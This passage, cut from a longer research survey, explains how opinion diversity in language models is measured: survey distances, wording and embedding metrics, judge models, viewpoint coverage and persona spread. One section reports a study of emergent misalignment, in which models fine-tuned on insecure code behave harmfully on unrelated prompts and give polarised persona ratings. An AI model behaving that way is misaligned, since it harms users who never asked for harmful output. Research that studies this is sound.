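|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Shuffling made every model worse, so the answers the models favoured carried some information about American opinion. Sorensen and colleagues concluded that entropy explains part of the similarity but that there may also be a real match. They called for further study.

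In the table, the gap between each base model and its post-trained version is at least as large with shuffled labels as with the real ones (for Gemma, it is 0.16 in both cases). The difference in spread is therefore enough to explain the whole gap, without assuming that post-training made the models favour less popular answers. The real labels also reduced the distance at least as much for the post-trained models as for the base models (for GPT-3, by 0.17 after post-training and 0.10 before). This doesn't prove that post-trained models match public opinion better once spread is accounted for, because shuffling has little effect on the distance for a flat distribution. But the results suggest that the distance grew in this study mostly because the models' answers narrowed, rather than because they shifted towards unpopular views.

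### The largest gaps are where people disagree

If models' opinions narrow regardless of what the public thinks, they should be furthest from people's opinions on the questions that divide people most. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed this directly by testing 25 models in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 short dilemmas, in which a user asks for advice on a choice between two actions. For example, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit to being afraid too. For each dilemma, ten people chose the action they thought was better, and each model gave 20 free-text answers. A judge model recorded which action each answer recommended.

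The gap on a dilemma is the difference between the share of people who favour a given action and the share of model answers that favour it. When people are evenly split between two actions, the largest possible gap is 50 percentage points, and many models came close to it. On these dilemmas, more than 91% of an average model's answers recommended the same action. The gaps were smaller on dilemmas where people agreed more.

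Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A model that always gives one answer is 50 points from an evenly split public, and only 10 points from a public split 90 to 10 if it picks the majority's side. But when 80% to 90% of the raters agreed, even the strongest models recommended the opposite in more than 15% of cases.

Using different models doesn't add much variety to the answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, to match the ten human raters, and average agreement among the models never fell below 83%. Ten coin tosses would average about 62% agreement on this measure.

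One reason for caution is that each dilemma had ten raters, so some of the even splits are accidents. If the wider public leans 65 to 35, ten people will still split five to five about 15% of the time. That effect is too small to explain agreement above 91%. A more important limitation is that the prompt required the model to recommend exactly one action, because most models otherwise often said that both were possible. The result therefore applies when a user insists on a clear recommendation, and a model whose answers converge on one action under this instruction might present both sides without it. The raters were also mostly from the United States and Britain. And since the study compares finished models, it can't show in which training round the answers converged.

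In the same study, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time on dilemmas without a strong human consensus. A model's distance from people on a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to its distance from them when it gives advice.

### Training a model to match people

Further training can also bring a model's answers closer to the public's. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA. The training target for each question was the share of people who chose each answer (say, 54%, 34%, 8% and 4%) instead of a single correct letter. Jo used cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares. On questions held out of training, the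 mean Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

Much of this gain may come only from changing how spread out the answer distributions are. Choosing one sampling temperature for all the questions, which flattens or sharpens every distribution without changing which answers are more likely, already brought the mean down to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question brought it down to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. The trained model came close to 0.11 on questions whose human answers it had never received.

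Jo also trained separate models on subjects such as religion, politics and COVID-19 and tested each on the other subjects. Nearly every combination reduced the distance, with the largest gains between related subjects, such as from politics to trust in institutions. However, training on OpinionQA made the model less accurate on a general knowledge test. Training on a different dataset, of short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved accuracy on that test but made the model's creative writing worse. It cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without the punchline. All of these results come from one very small model, so the side effects may not occur in larger ones.

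Two other projects suggest that this kind of training needs enough examples, and that it can bring the spread of a model's answers close to the human level without matching the full distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four models on three opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio was within 10% of the ideal value of 1 in all twelve combinations of model and survey, but a small training set could make the spread less human-like than before. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average variance of a model's answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 observed in people. However, the full distributions still differed from the human ones on at least 21 of the 22 questions, according to a statistical test.

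### Which people, and from when?

Every distance in this section depends on which population is chosen, and the ideal one may not be available. Sorensen and colleagues' hypothesis concerned internet users, but no survey covers that population, so they tested it on national publics instead. National averages also hide disagreement within a country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. Using smaller groups avoids this but makes the estimates of human opinion noisier. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with narrow demographic groups from the World Values Survey. The uncertainty around its Wasserstein distances was widest for the groups with the fewest respondents, so a small change in distance from such a group may only reflect sampling noise.

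Survey answers also go out of date. The polls in OpinionQA date from 2017 to 2021, and GlobalOpinionQA includes a question about how President Obama is handling the world economic crisis. If public opinion has changed since then, a model trained on recent text may be close to current opinion but far from the survey answers. This matters less in a study that follows one model over several rounds, because the reference data stay the same and any change in distance must come from the model or from how it was tested. But it remains unknown whether the change brought the model closer to current public opinion.

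Researchers also disagree about whether to try to reduce these distances. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" and warn developers against optimising for it blindly, since a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices. Sorensen and colleagues think more pluralism on such measures is often a worthwhile goal in itself.

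Jo's experiment gives a more practical reason for the warning. Training on OpinionQA cut the distance on survey questions by about 40%. Jo then asked the model open questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 answers to each. The answers were not discernibly different from the original model's.

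## How is diversity measured in free-text answers?

Multiple-choice tests cover only part of how people use a language model, since someone who asks a chatbot about immigration seldom gives it a list of answers to choose from. Jo found that a change in survey answers may not carry over to open questions. A fixed list of options also prevents a model from arguing both sides or supporting a policy for an unexpected reason. Yet Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that tests of pluralism still rely mostly on multiple-choice and question-answering tasks.

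Researchers can compare sampled free-text answers by wording, meaning or stance. These don't always change together, because two answers can express the same opinion in different words or opposite opinions in nearly the same words.

### Wording: distinct n-grams and self-BLEU

An n-gram is a sequence of n words (or tokens) in a row. Researchers measure distinct n-grams by pooling all the answers and dividing the number of different n-grams by the total number. A result of 1 means no n-gram occurs twice. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, calculate this ratio for n from 1 to 5 and multiply the five results.

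Self-BLEU measures how much a set of answers repeat each other's wording. It is based on BLEU, a machine-translation metric that scores how much a text's n-grams overlap with those of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against all the others and averages the results, so a higher value means more repetition.

Neither measure depends on what the words mean. "The country should admit more immigrants" and "The country should admit fewer immigrants" are opposite opinions, but only 7 of their 12 words are distinct (58%). If the second sentence is instead "We ought to let more people settle here", the two answers express the same opinion, but 13 of their 14 words are distinct (93%).

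Longer texts also tend to have a lower ratio, because common words recur. This matters when comparing checkpoints, whose answers can differ greatly in length. On the controversial questions that Lake and colleagues used, the average answer grew from 37 words before post-training to 412 after. Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, which divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from equally many random draws from the vocabulary.

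In mathematics, the n-gram diversity of a model's answers is a good guide to its token entropy. Jin and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems under four settings, of which one pushed token entropy down, one left it alone and two pushed it up. The Spearman correlation between entropy and n-gram diversity over the course of training, which is 1 when the two always rise and fall together, averaged about 0.88 across the four settings.

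This doesn't establish a similar link for opinions, because Jin and colleagues tested no opinion questions and token entropy is an unreliable guide to the spread of answers. Evidence from open-ended tasks suggests a looser connection. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's wording could become more varied after post-training while its meaning became less varied.

### Meaning: embeddings and the Vendi score

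An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The simplest measure of semantic diversity averages this over every pair of answers:

mean pairwise distance = 1 − average cosine similarity

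The Vendi score expresses the same similarities as an effective number of different texts. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), took the idea from ecology, where the exponential of entropy measures the diversity of species. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the similarity of every pair of answers into a square table, with 1 on the diagonal because each answer is identical to itself.
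2. Divide every entry by n, the number of answers.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues, which show how its total weight divides among independent directions. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score for n answers is 1 when they are all identical and n when they are all completely dissimilar. Because the maximum depends on n, a study should sample the same number of answers in every round.

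Suppose a model gives four answers about admitting more immigrants, two for and two against, and the answers within each camp are identical. If the similarity between the camps is s, the four eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2, (1 − s)/2, 0 and 0. With s = 0, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is 2, which matches the number of camps. But two opposed sentences on the same topic may well have a similarity of 0.8. The eigenvalues are then 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the score drops to 1.38, although the answers are still split two to two.

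| Four answers | Similarity between different answers | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance | Effective number of stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for, two against | 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Two for, two against | 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Two for, two against | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.01 | 2 |
| All for, with four different reasons | 0.6 | 2.56 | 0.40 | 1 |

The last row is more worrying because a model that always supports the policy, but gives a different reason each time, scores much higher than an evenly divided model whose answers share most of their words. The two embedding measures agree here, but neither independently confirms the other, because both use the same similarities.

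Sentences with opposite meanings can have high similarity scores. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differed only in the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes such results to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and does not account for negation.

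Embeddings may be more sensitive to stance than they appear in simple comparisons. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two but restate it by rewriting the whole sentence, so a simple comparison confuses stance with wording. In such a comparison, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that in all 180 cases, reversing a decision appeared to move its embedding less than restating it did. In a controlled design that separated the two effects, reversal moved the embedding more than restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

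Embeddings carry information about stance, but a model's sampled answers on opposite sides of a question tend to use the same words. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) describes this overlap as the main difficulty in searching for arguments on one side of a claim. Diversity scores based on embeddings can therefore miss a real split of opinion, so a study of expressed values also needs stance labels.

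### Contradiction scores

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier is trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues turn its output into a diversity score. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication in each direction, then average the two results. The diversity score is 1 minus the mean of these averages over all pairs. It is near 0 when the answers all imply each other, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

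With a perfect classifier, the evenly divided model in the table would score 1.33, however similar the wording of the two camps. The model with four different reasons for the same policy would score about 1 if those reasons neither implied nor contradicted each other. The divided model should score higher, as it does here, but the Vendi score ranks it lower in all three versions of the split, and the mean pairwise distance ranks it lower in two.

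Classifiers are less reliable on long answers because they are trained on single sentences. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compare the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. With this method, two essays that make the same points in a different order may look unrelated. A contradiction may also concern a side issue. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions between a model's answers to value-laden questions reflected several stances or incoherence.

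### Stance labels from a judge model

The most direct method is to have a second language model, the judge, read each answer and label its stance. The researcher then treats the labels like survey options and calculates their entropy, with the same correction for small samples. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". With five answers per question and four labels, entropy can take only six values, so the researcher can detect small changes only by averaging over many questions.

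The list of labels affects the result. If the only labels are "support", "oppose" and "neutral", a refusal and a careful essay on both sides may both count as neutral. Stance entropy is zero both for a model that always presents both sides and for one that always says yes, so a study needs to report the share of each label as well as the entropy.

Language models used as judges make systematic errors. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 762 opinions about 100 controversial topics, with each opinion rewritten in five ways. Leading models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. An example would be "Immigration does strain housing, but the country should still admit more people", which supports immigration although it opens with an argument against it.

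Even random labeling errors can make narrowing look smaller than it is. Suppose a model goes from an even split between "support" and "oppose" to unanimous support, and the judge mislabels 10% of answers in each direction. The measured entropy of the even split is still 1 bit, but that of the unanimous answers is 0.47 bits instead of 0, so the measured fall is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

A judge that changes between rounds is worse, because the labels can then change while the tracked model stays the same. The judge can change when a company updates or withdraws a commercial model. Researchers can avoid this by saving every answer and having one fixed version of the judge label all the rounds together. The judge's instructions must stay fixed too. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote the judge's prompt for a benchmark called OP-Bench. Under the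 original prompt, the judge assessed whether a user would feel that the whole answer represented their view, which often favoured one-sided answers. Under the new prompt, the judge gave credit if the user's view appeared among several.

### Checking the judge against people

To validate a judge, people label a random sample of the same answers without knowing which round each came from. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

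κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters more as a model's answers narrow. If people and the judge each label half the answers "support" and half "oppose", 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If both label 90% of the answers "support", the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. Checking the judge separately in every round is also worthwhile, because training can make answers longer or more hedged, and a judge that labeled the earlier answers accurately may make more mistakes on the new ones.

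Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, checked a language-model judge against an unusually large set of human ratings. They asked 1,208 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their own views. For 15 political questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro then predicted each person's rating from that person's written opinion and their ratings of other models' answers. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 points from averaging the person's other ratings.

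The paper reports an average rank correlation of 0.88 between models' scores based on human ratings and those based on Gemini's predictions. But each rerun in that average replaced only one model's human ratings with Gemini's predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by Gemini's predictions, using the published scores, gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came seventh by human ratings and first by Gemini's. The human scores are close together (0.22 to 0.36), so some of this reordering is noise, but a tracking study would be looking for differences of about that size.

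### Can variety move inside a single answer?

All the measures so far compare one answer with another. Lake and colleagues argue that such comparisons miss the variety within each answer. In their view, post-training removes unhelpful material and combines the rest into longer answers, so that one answer from the chat model covers what would have been spread across several answers from the base model.

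Their stance labels support this, since the Llama 2 chat model gave both sides far more often than the base model. They also tested for lost content by comparing each base-model answer to 50 open-ended questions from online forums with the chat model's answer. They measured the overlap by counting shared words and by having GPT-4 rate how much of the content reappeared. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base-model answer was. From these comparisons, they found that the lost content tended to come from unhelpful answers.

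The argument explains part of the loss of variety between answers, but it has several gaps. GPT-4 has itself been through post-training, so it may rate as unhelpful the views that post-training tends to remove. Some of the controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, were closer to disputes of fact than of value. Answers can also converge without being longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to these questions averaged 98 words, a quarter of the length of the Llama 2 chat model's, and resembled each other even more. The stance analysis covered only Llama 2, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's short answers each included several views or all repeated the same one.

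The label "both" is also coarse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct viewpoints among Americans on gun control, and they consider yes-or-no questions unsuitable for benchmarking this kind of pluralism. An answer could count as "both" while covering only two of the six viewpoints.

### Counting the views within an answer

A better test starts from a list of views that people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out two scores:

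coverage = views in the answer that people hold / all views that people hold

validity = views in the answer that people hold / all views in the answer

Suppose a list contains six views that people hold, and an answer presents four views, three of which are on the list. The answer's coverage is 3/6, or 0.50, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. Without the validity score, a model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including ones that nobody holds. Both scores depend on who drew up the list.

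The earlier *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used an NLI classifier to detect values in an answer, and had people and GPT-4 judge which of two answers was more pluralistic. Comparing answers in pairs can show that one checkpoint's answers are broader than another's, but not how many views are missing from both.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built their list of viewpoints for a benchmark called OvertonBench. They asked participants to write short opinions on 60 questions and vote on each other's statements, then grouped people who voted alike. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating of how well the answer represents them is at least 4 out of 5. This is stricter than checking whether the answer mentions the viewpoint.

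The eight models, all post-trained, each covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average, and all eight together covered only 69%. An answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would score about 17%, so the models represented more than one viewpoint, consistent with Lake and colleagues' argument. When viewpoints are weighted by the number of people who hold them, satisfying only the largest group on every question would score 52%, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training raised or lowered coverage.

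Two newer methods use existing text instead of new surveys. PluralEval, by Mundada and colleagues, breaks crowd discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief, so a model may present fewer views to a user who has taken a side than to one who asks a neutral question. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* groups sentences from book reviews into topics, and reviews with similar combinations of topics into perspectives. It then measures how many perspectives the model covers and how much their frequencies differ from the human ones. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the comparison uses human samples the same size as the model's output, which matters because a larger set of texts will usually cover more perspectives.

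A tracking study can use such a list to test whether variety between answers has moved into individual answers or disappeared. For each question, the study needs the average number of views per answer and the number of different views across all the sampled answers. Suppose that at round 0 each of ten answers presents one view, and all six views on the list appear at least once. At round 3, every answer presents the same three views. The average per answer has risen from one to three, while the total has fallen from six to three. Each user now reads a broader answer, but half of the views no longer appear. If variety had only moved into individual answers, the total would have stayed at six.

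## How is variation across personas measured?

A model may still express a view when a user asks for it, even if it no longer gives that view by default. Steerable pluralism requires this ability. To test for it, researchers tell the model to take on many different personas and measure how much its answers vary across them. This variation is the model's persona spread.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had language models play 100 short personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. As each persona, a model rated the 30 items of a moral questionnaire from 0 to 5. One item is that all children need to learn respect for authority. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and repeated each combination of persona and item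 ten times, which gave 30,000 ratings per model.

### Variation within and between personas

Ratings in such a table can differ because the model gives the same persona different answers on different tries, or because it answers differently for different personas. Only the second kind of difference shows that the persona's profile affects the answers.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question equally often as a retired farmer and as a trade unionist:

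| Farmer answers yes | Unionist answers yes | Pooled entropy | Mean entropy within personas | Between personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Pooled entropy is 1 bit in every row. In the top row the two personas answer identically, and in the bottom row they always disagree. The last column is the mutual information between persona and answer, which makes up the rest of the pooled entropy, as it did for different questions.

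For ratings on a scale, researchers usually split the variance instead:

total variance = mean variance within personas + variance of the personas' average ratings

The share of the total that lies between personas is called the intraclass correlation.

Separating differences between personas from random variation requires several answers from each persona. With one answer each, the two can't be distinguished. With a few answers, the personas' averages still differ by chance. If every persona answers yes half the time and each answers five times, the variance of their averages will be about 0.05 (0.25 divided by 5), although the true variance between personas is zero. Dividing the variance within personas by the number of answers per persona, and subtracting the result from the variance of the averages, removes this bias.

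People change their answers too. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses the answers of 2,058 Americans who responded to the same questions on two occasions. After removing differences between items, about 61% of the variance came from stable differences between people and 39% from changes between the occasions. Of those 61 points, 55 came from differences in how people answered particular items and 6 from some people giving higher ratings in general. Averaging each persona's ratings over the whole questionnaire could therefore miss most of the differences between personas, so it is better to calculate the spread item by item.

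### An early comparison of aligned and unaligned models

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used this distinction to test whether alignment makes simulated people more alike. They compared ten 7-billion-parameter models, in five pairs of aligned and unaligned versions. These models are now of historical interest.

In one task, 150 simulated people twice named the colour they associated with each of 199 words. The researchers compared the distance between a person's own two colours with the average distance between different people's colours. If people have different associations, the distance between different people's colours should be larger. The diversity score is the average absolute difference between the two distances, divided by √2. Humans scored 15.82, and every model scored lower.

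In the other task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A clustering method then estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each item. Among humans, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few unaligned models reached the human level, and the models mostly failed to reproduce humans' greater disagreement about politicians.

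Aligned models were generally less diverse, apart from some results for Gemma. In a regression, the estimated average effect of alignment was −0.495 on the colour score and −0.079 on the probability of more than one concept. Llama 2, the only true base model, was excluded from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. The remaining pairs therefore show the effect of preference optimisation on models that developers had already fine-tuned, and all of them used AI-generated preferences.

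As a control, Murthy and colleagues replaced the personas before the question with unrelated Wikipedia sentences, either intact or with their words scrambled. This raised diversity more than the personas did, so some of the apparent spread across personas may be a reaction to any change in the prompt.

Random choices can also raise the colour score. Suppose two colours are a distance D apart. If half of the simulated people always choose one and half always choose the other, each person's own distance is 0, the average distance between people is about D/2, and the score is D/(2√2). If everyone instead picks one of the two at random, each person's own distance is either 0 or D. Both values differ by D/2 from the average distance between people, so the published formula again gives D/(2√2). The top and bottom rows of the table above therefore get the same score.

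### The shape of a simulated population

Personas can differ on every questionnaire item and still differ in fewer ways than people do. For example, they might all fall on a single line from conservative to liberal. To detect this, *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each persona's answers as a point in a space with one dimension per item, and compares the cloud of points with the cloud for real people.

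The researchers built personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. They removed incomplete or contradictory combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144 personas. Eight post-trained models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers also had answers to the personality questionnaire from 2,058 Americans.

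They used three measures of the cloud's shape:

- **Coverage** is the share of the human cloud that the personas reach. Around each human respondent, the researchers draw a ball just large enough to reach that person's k-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the fraction of these balls that contain at least one persona.
- **Uniformity** measures how evenly the personas are scattered, using the Hopkins statistic, which comes from research on how plants are distributed. It compares the distance from random locations to the nearest persona with the distance from randomly chosen personas to their nearest neighbour.
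- **Complexity** is the number of independent directions in which personas vary, estimated by the local intrinsic dimension. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat surface it quadruples that number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2 to the power of d.

The formula for the Hopkins statistic is

H = Σ distance from random locations / (Σ distance from random locations + Σ distance from personas)

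H is about 0.5 when the personas are scattered at random. It rises above 0.5 as they become less uniformly spread, and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters, because each persona then has a close neighbour while most random locations are far from any persona. H falls towards 0 when the personas are spaced like points on a grid.

The local intrinsic dimension around a persona depends on the distances r₁ to rₖ to its k nearest neighbours:

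local intrinsic dimension = −1 / [average of log(rⱼ / rₖ) over the k − 1 nearer neighbours]

A population needs all three properties. In one of the paper's illustrations, a single line passes through most of the cloud of human data points and has a coverage of 0.89, although it has only one dimension.

These are the results for the personality questionnaire:

| | Coverage | Hopkins | Local dimension | Effective number of answers | Fidelity | Gap between high and low |
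|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
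| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – | – |

The effective number of answers is the inverse Simpson index over the five options, averaged over the items. No model matched people on every measure. Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human cloud but had only half the human complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her would rank first if judged only on uniformity and complexity, but it reached only 6% of the human cloud. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped.

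Some of the difference between the personas' answers and people's answers may come from the choice of personas. Xiao and colleagues deliberately included unusual combinations of attributes, so their personas are not a representative sample of Americans. But when they gave Qwen3-32B the human respondents' own profiles, its answers also fell into separate clusters.

### Following a persona too closely

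Fidelity in the table is the rank correlation between the trait level in the profile (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score for that trait. The last column is the gap between the average scores of high and low personas, measured in within-group standard deviations. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of more than 6 standard deviations. The models that followed their personas most closely gave high and low personas scores at opposite ends of the scale, which Xiao and colleagues call a trade-off between fidelity and diversity.

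The paper compares these gaps with typical differences between groups of people, which are about 0.1 to 0.5. This comparison is too harsh, because "high" and "low" personas differ on the trait by definition. If people were sorted by a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4 standard deviations on this measure. The five most faithful models have gaps of 7.7 to 13.7, which are still well above that. The trade-off is also partly built into the two measures, since both rise as the groups overlap less.

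Low fidelity didn't make a population more like a human one. MiniMax-M2-Her had the smallest gap and the lowest coverage. Its variety was probably mostly noise, since only 17% of the stylistic variation in its self-introductions was between personas, and the rest was between introductions by the same persona.

### What training for role-play does

Two series of models in the study can be compared before and after training on personas. In one, supervised fine-tuning on literary characters turned Llama-3.1-8B into CoSER-Llama-8B. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the effective number of answers fell from 3.36 to 1.36. About 84% of CoSER-Llama-8B's answers were "neither agree nor disagree". Fidelity also fell, so the personas became less accurate as well as less varied.

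The second series starts from Qwen3-32B and ends with HER-32B, which went through persona-specific supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate the stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Coverage fell at each step, from 0.64 to 0.56 to 0.38. Complexity fell from 5.1 to 4.6, then rose to 6.8, so reinforcement learning seems to have added variety mostly outside the human range.

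On the moral dilemmas, however, the effective number of answers rose from 2.99 to 4.27 in the Llama pair, and from 1.83 to 1.95 and then 3.21 in the Qwen series. The paper's conclusion that role-play training narrows a population therefore holds for personality but not for moral judgements, which are closer to expressed values. The wider range of moral answers may partly be noise, because the study separates variation within personas from variation between them only for the self-introductions. In those, the share between personas fell in both series.

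All of these comparisons start from models that had already been post-trained, so they show the effect of additional training on personas but can't show whether the original post-training reduced persona spread. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because these don't reliably follow instructions to play a persona, and this failure would be hard to distinguish from a real lack of range.

### Susceptibility and robustness

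Costa and colleagues summarise their table of ratings in two numbers. Susceptibility measures how much ratings vary between personas. To calculate it, they take each persona's average rating on an item, find the standard deviation of these averages across personas, and average the result over all items. Robustness is higher when a persona's repeated ratings of the same item vary less. To calculate it, they find the standard deviation of the repeated ratings in each cell, average it over all cells and divide 1 by the result.

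Among 15 models, susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04, but robustness ranged from about 3.3 to 108. Most of the variation in robustness was between model families, and Claude models were by far the most robust. Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training determines robustness and pre-training determines susceptibility. Comparing finished models can't show whether this is right, because companies differ in how they do both pre-training and post-training.

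In a later study, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) made the comparison before and after a training round. They fine-tuned four models on code with security flaws. Such training can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code. The starting models, which the paper calls "base", had all been through post-training. Each version then answered the moral questionnaire as the same 100 personas.

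After training on insecure code, susceptibility rose by 70% on average, and the ratings moved to the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. If one persona's rating moves from 2 to 0 and another's from 3 to 5, the standard deviation between them grows from 0.5 to 2.5, although there are still only two positions. Susceptibility measures how far apart the personas are, so it can rise without the personas taking more positions. A tracking study therefore also needs the distribution of the ratings or an effective number of answers.

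Robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the harmful data. The changes in ratings were larger after insecure code. Among the cells with unstable ratings, 67% to 71% varied by a single point after secure code, while 49% to 74% varied by two or more points after insecure code.

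The pattern also appeared on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-4o's susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code and 1% after training on secure code. GPT-4o could still follow simple instructions, and in a separate test it looked up and returned a number without a mistake in 300 attempts. Other harmful training data had weaker effects in two Qwen models, where bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice raised susceptibility by 4% to 16%. Several of these increases were small compared with their standard errors.

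Costa and Vicente also examined how one model, Qwen3-235B, represents personas internally. After training on insecure code, its final-layer representations of 1,000 persona prompts varied along 10.5% fewer effective dimensions, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. So the personas' answers could move further apart while the model's internal distinctions between them became simpler.

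### Lost range or a refusal to stereotype?

A small persona spread may be appropriate, because a profile that gives only a person's age, gender and job doesn't determine most of their opinions. A model that gave every farmer one opinion on immigration and every trade unionist the opposite one would have a large persona spread, but only because it stereotyped them. Judging the spread therefore requires knowing how much real people's answers vary with the characteristics in the profile.

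Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this directly in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built personas from 14,000 European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes, including country, education and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The figures below are averages over the questions, given as percentages of the total variance in people's answers.

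| | Explained by the profile | Not explained by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 81% |
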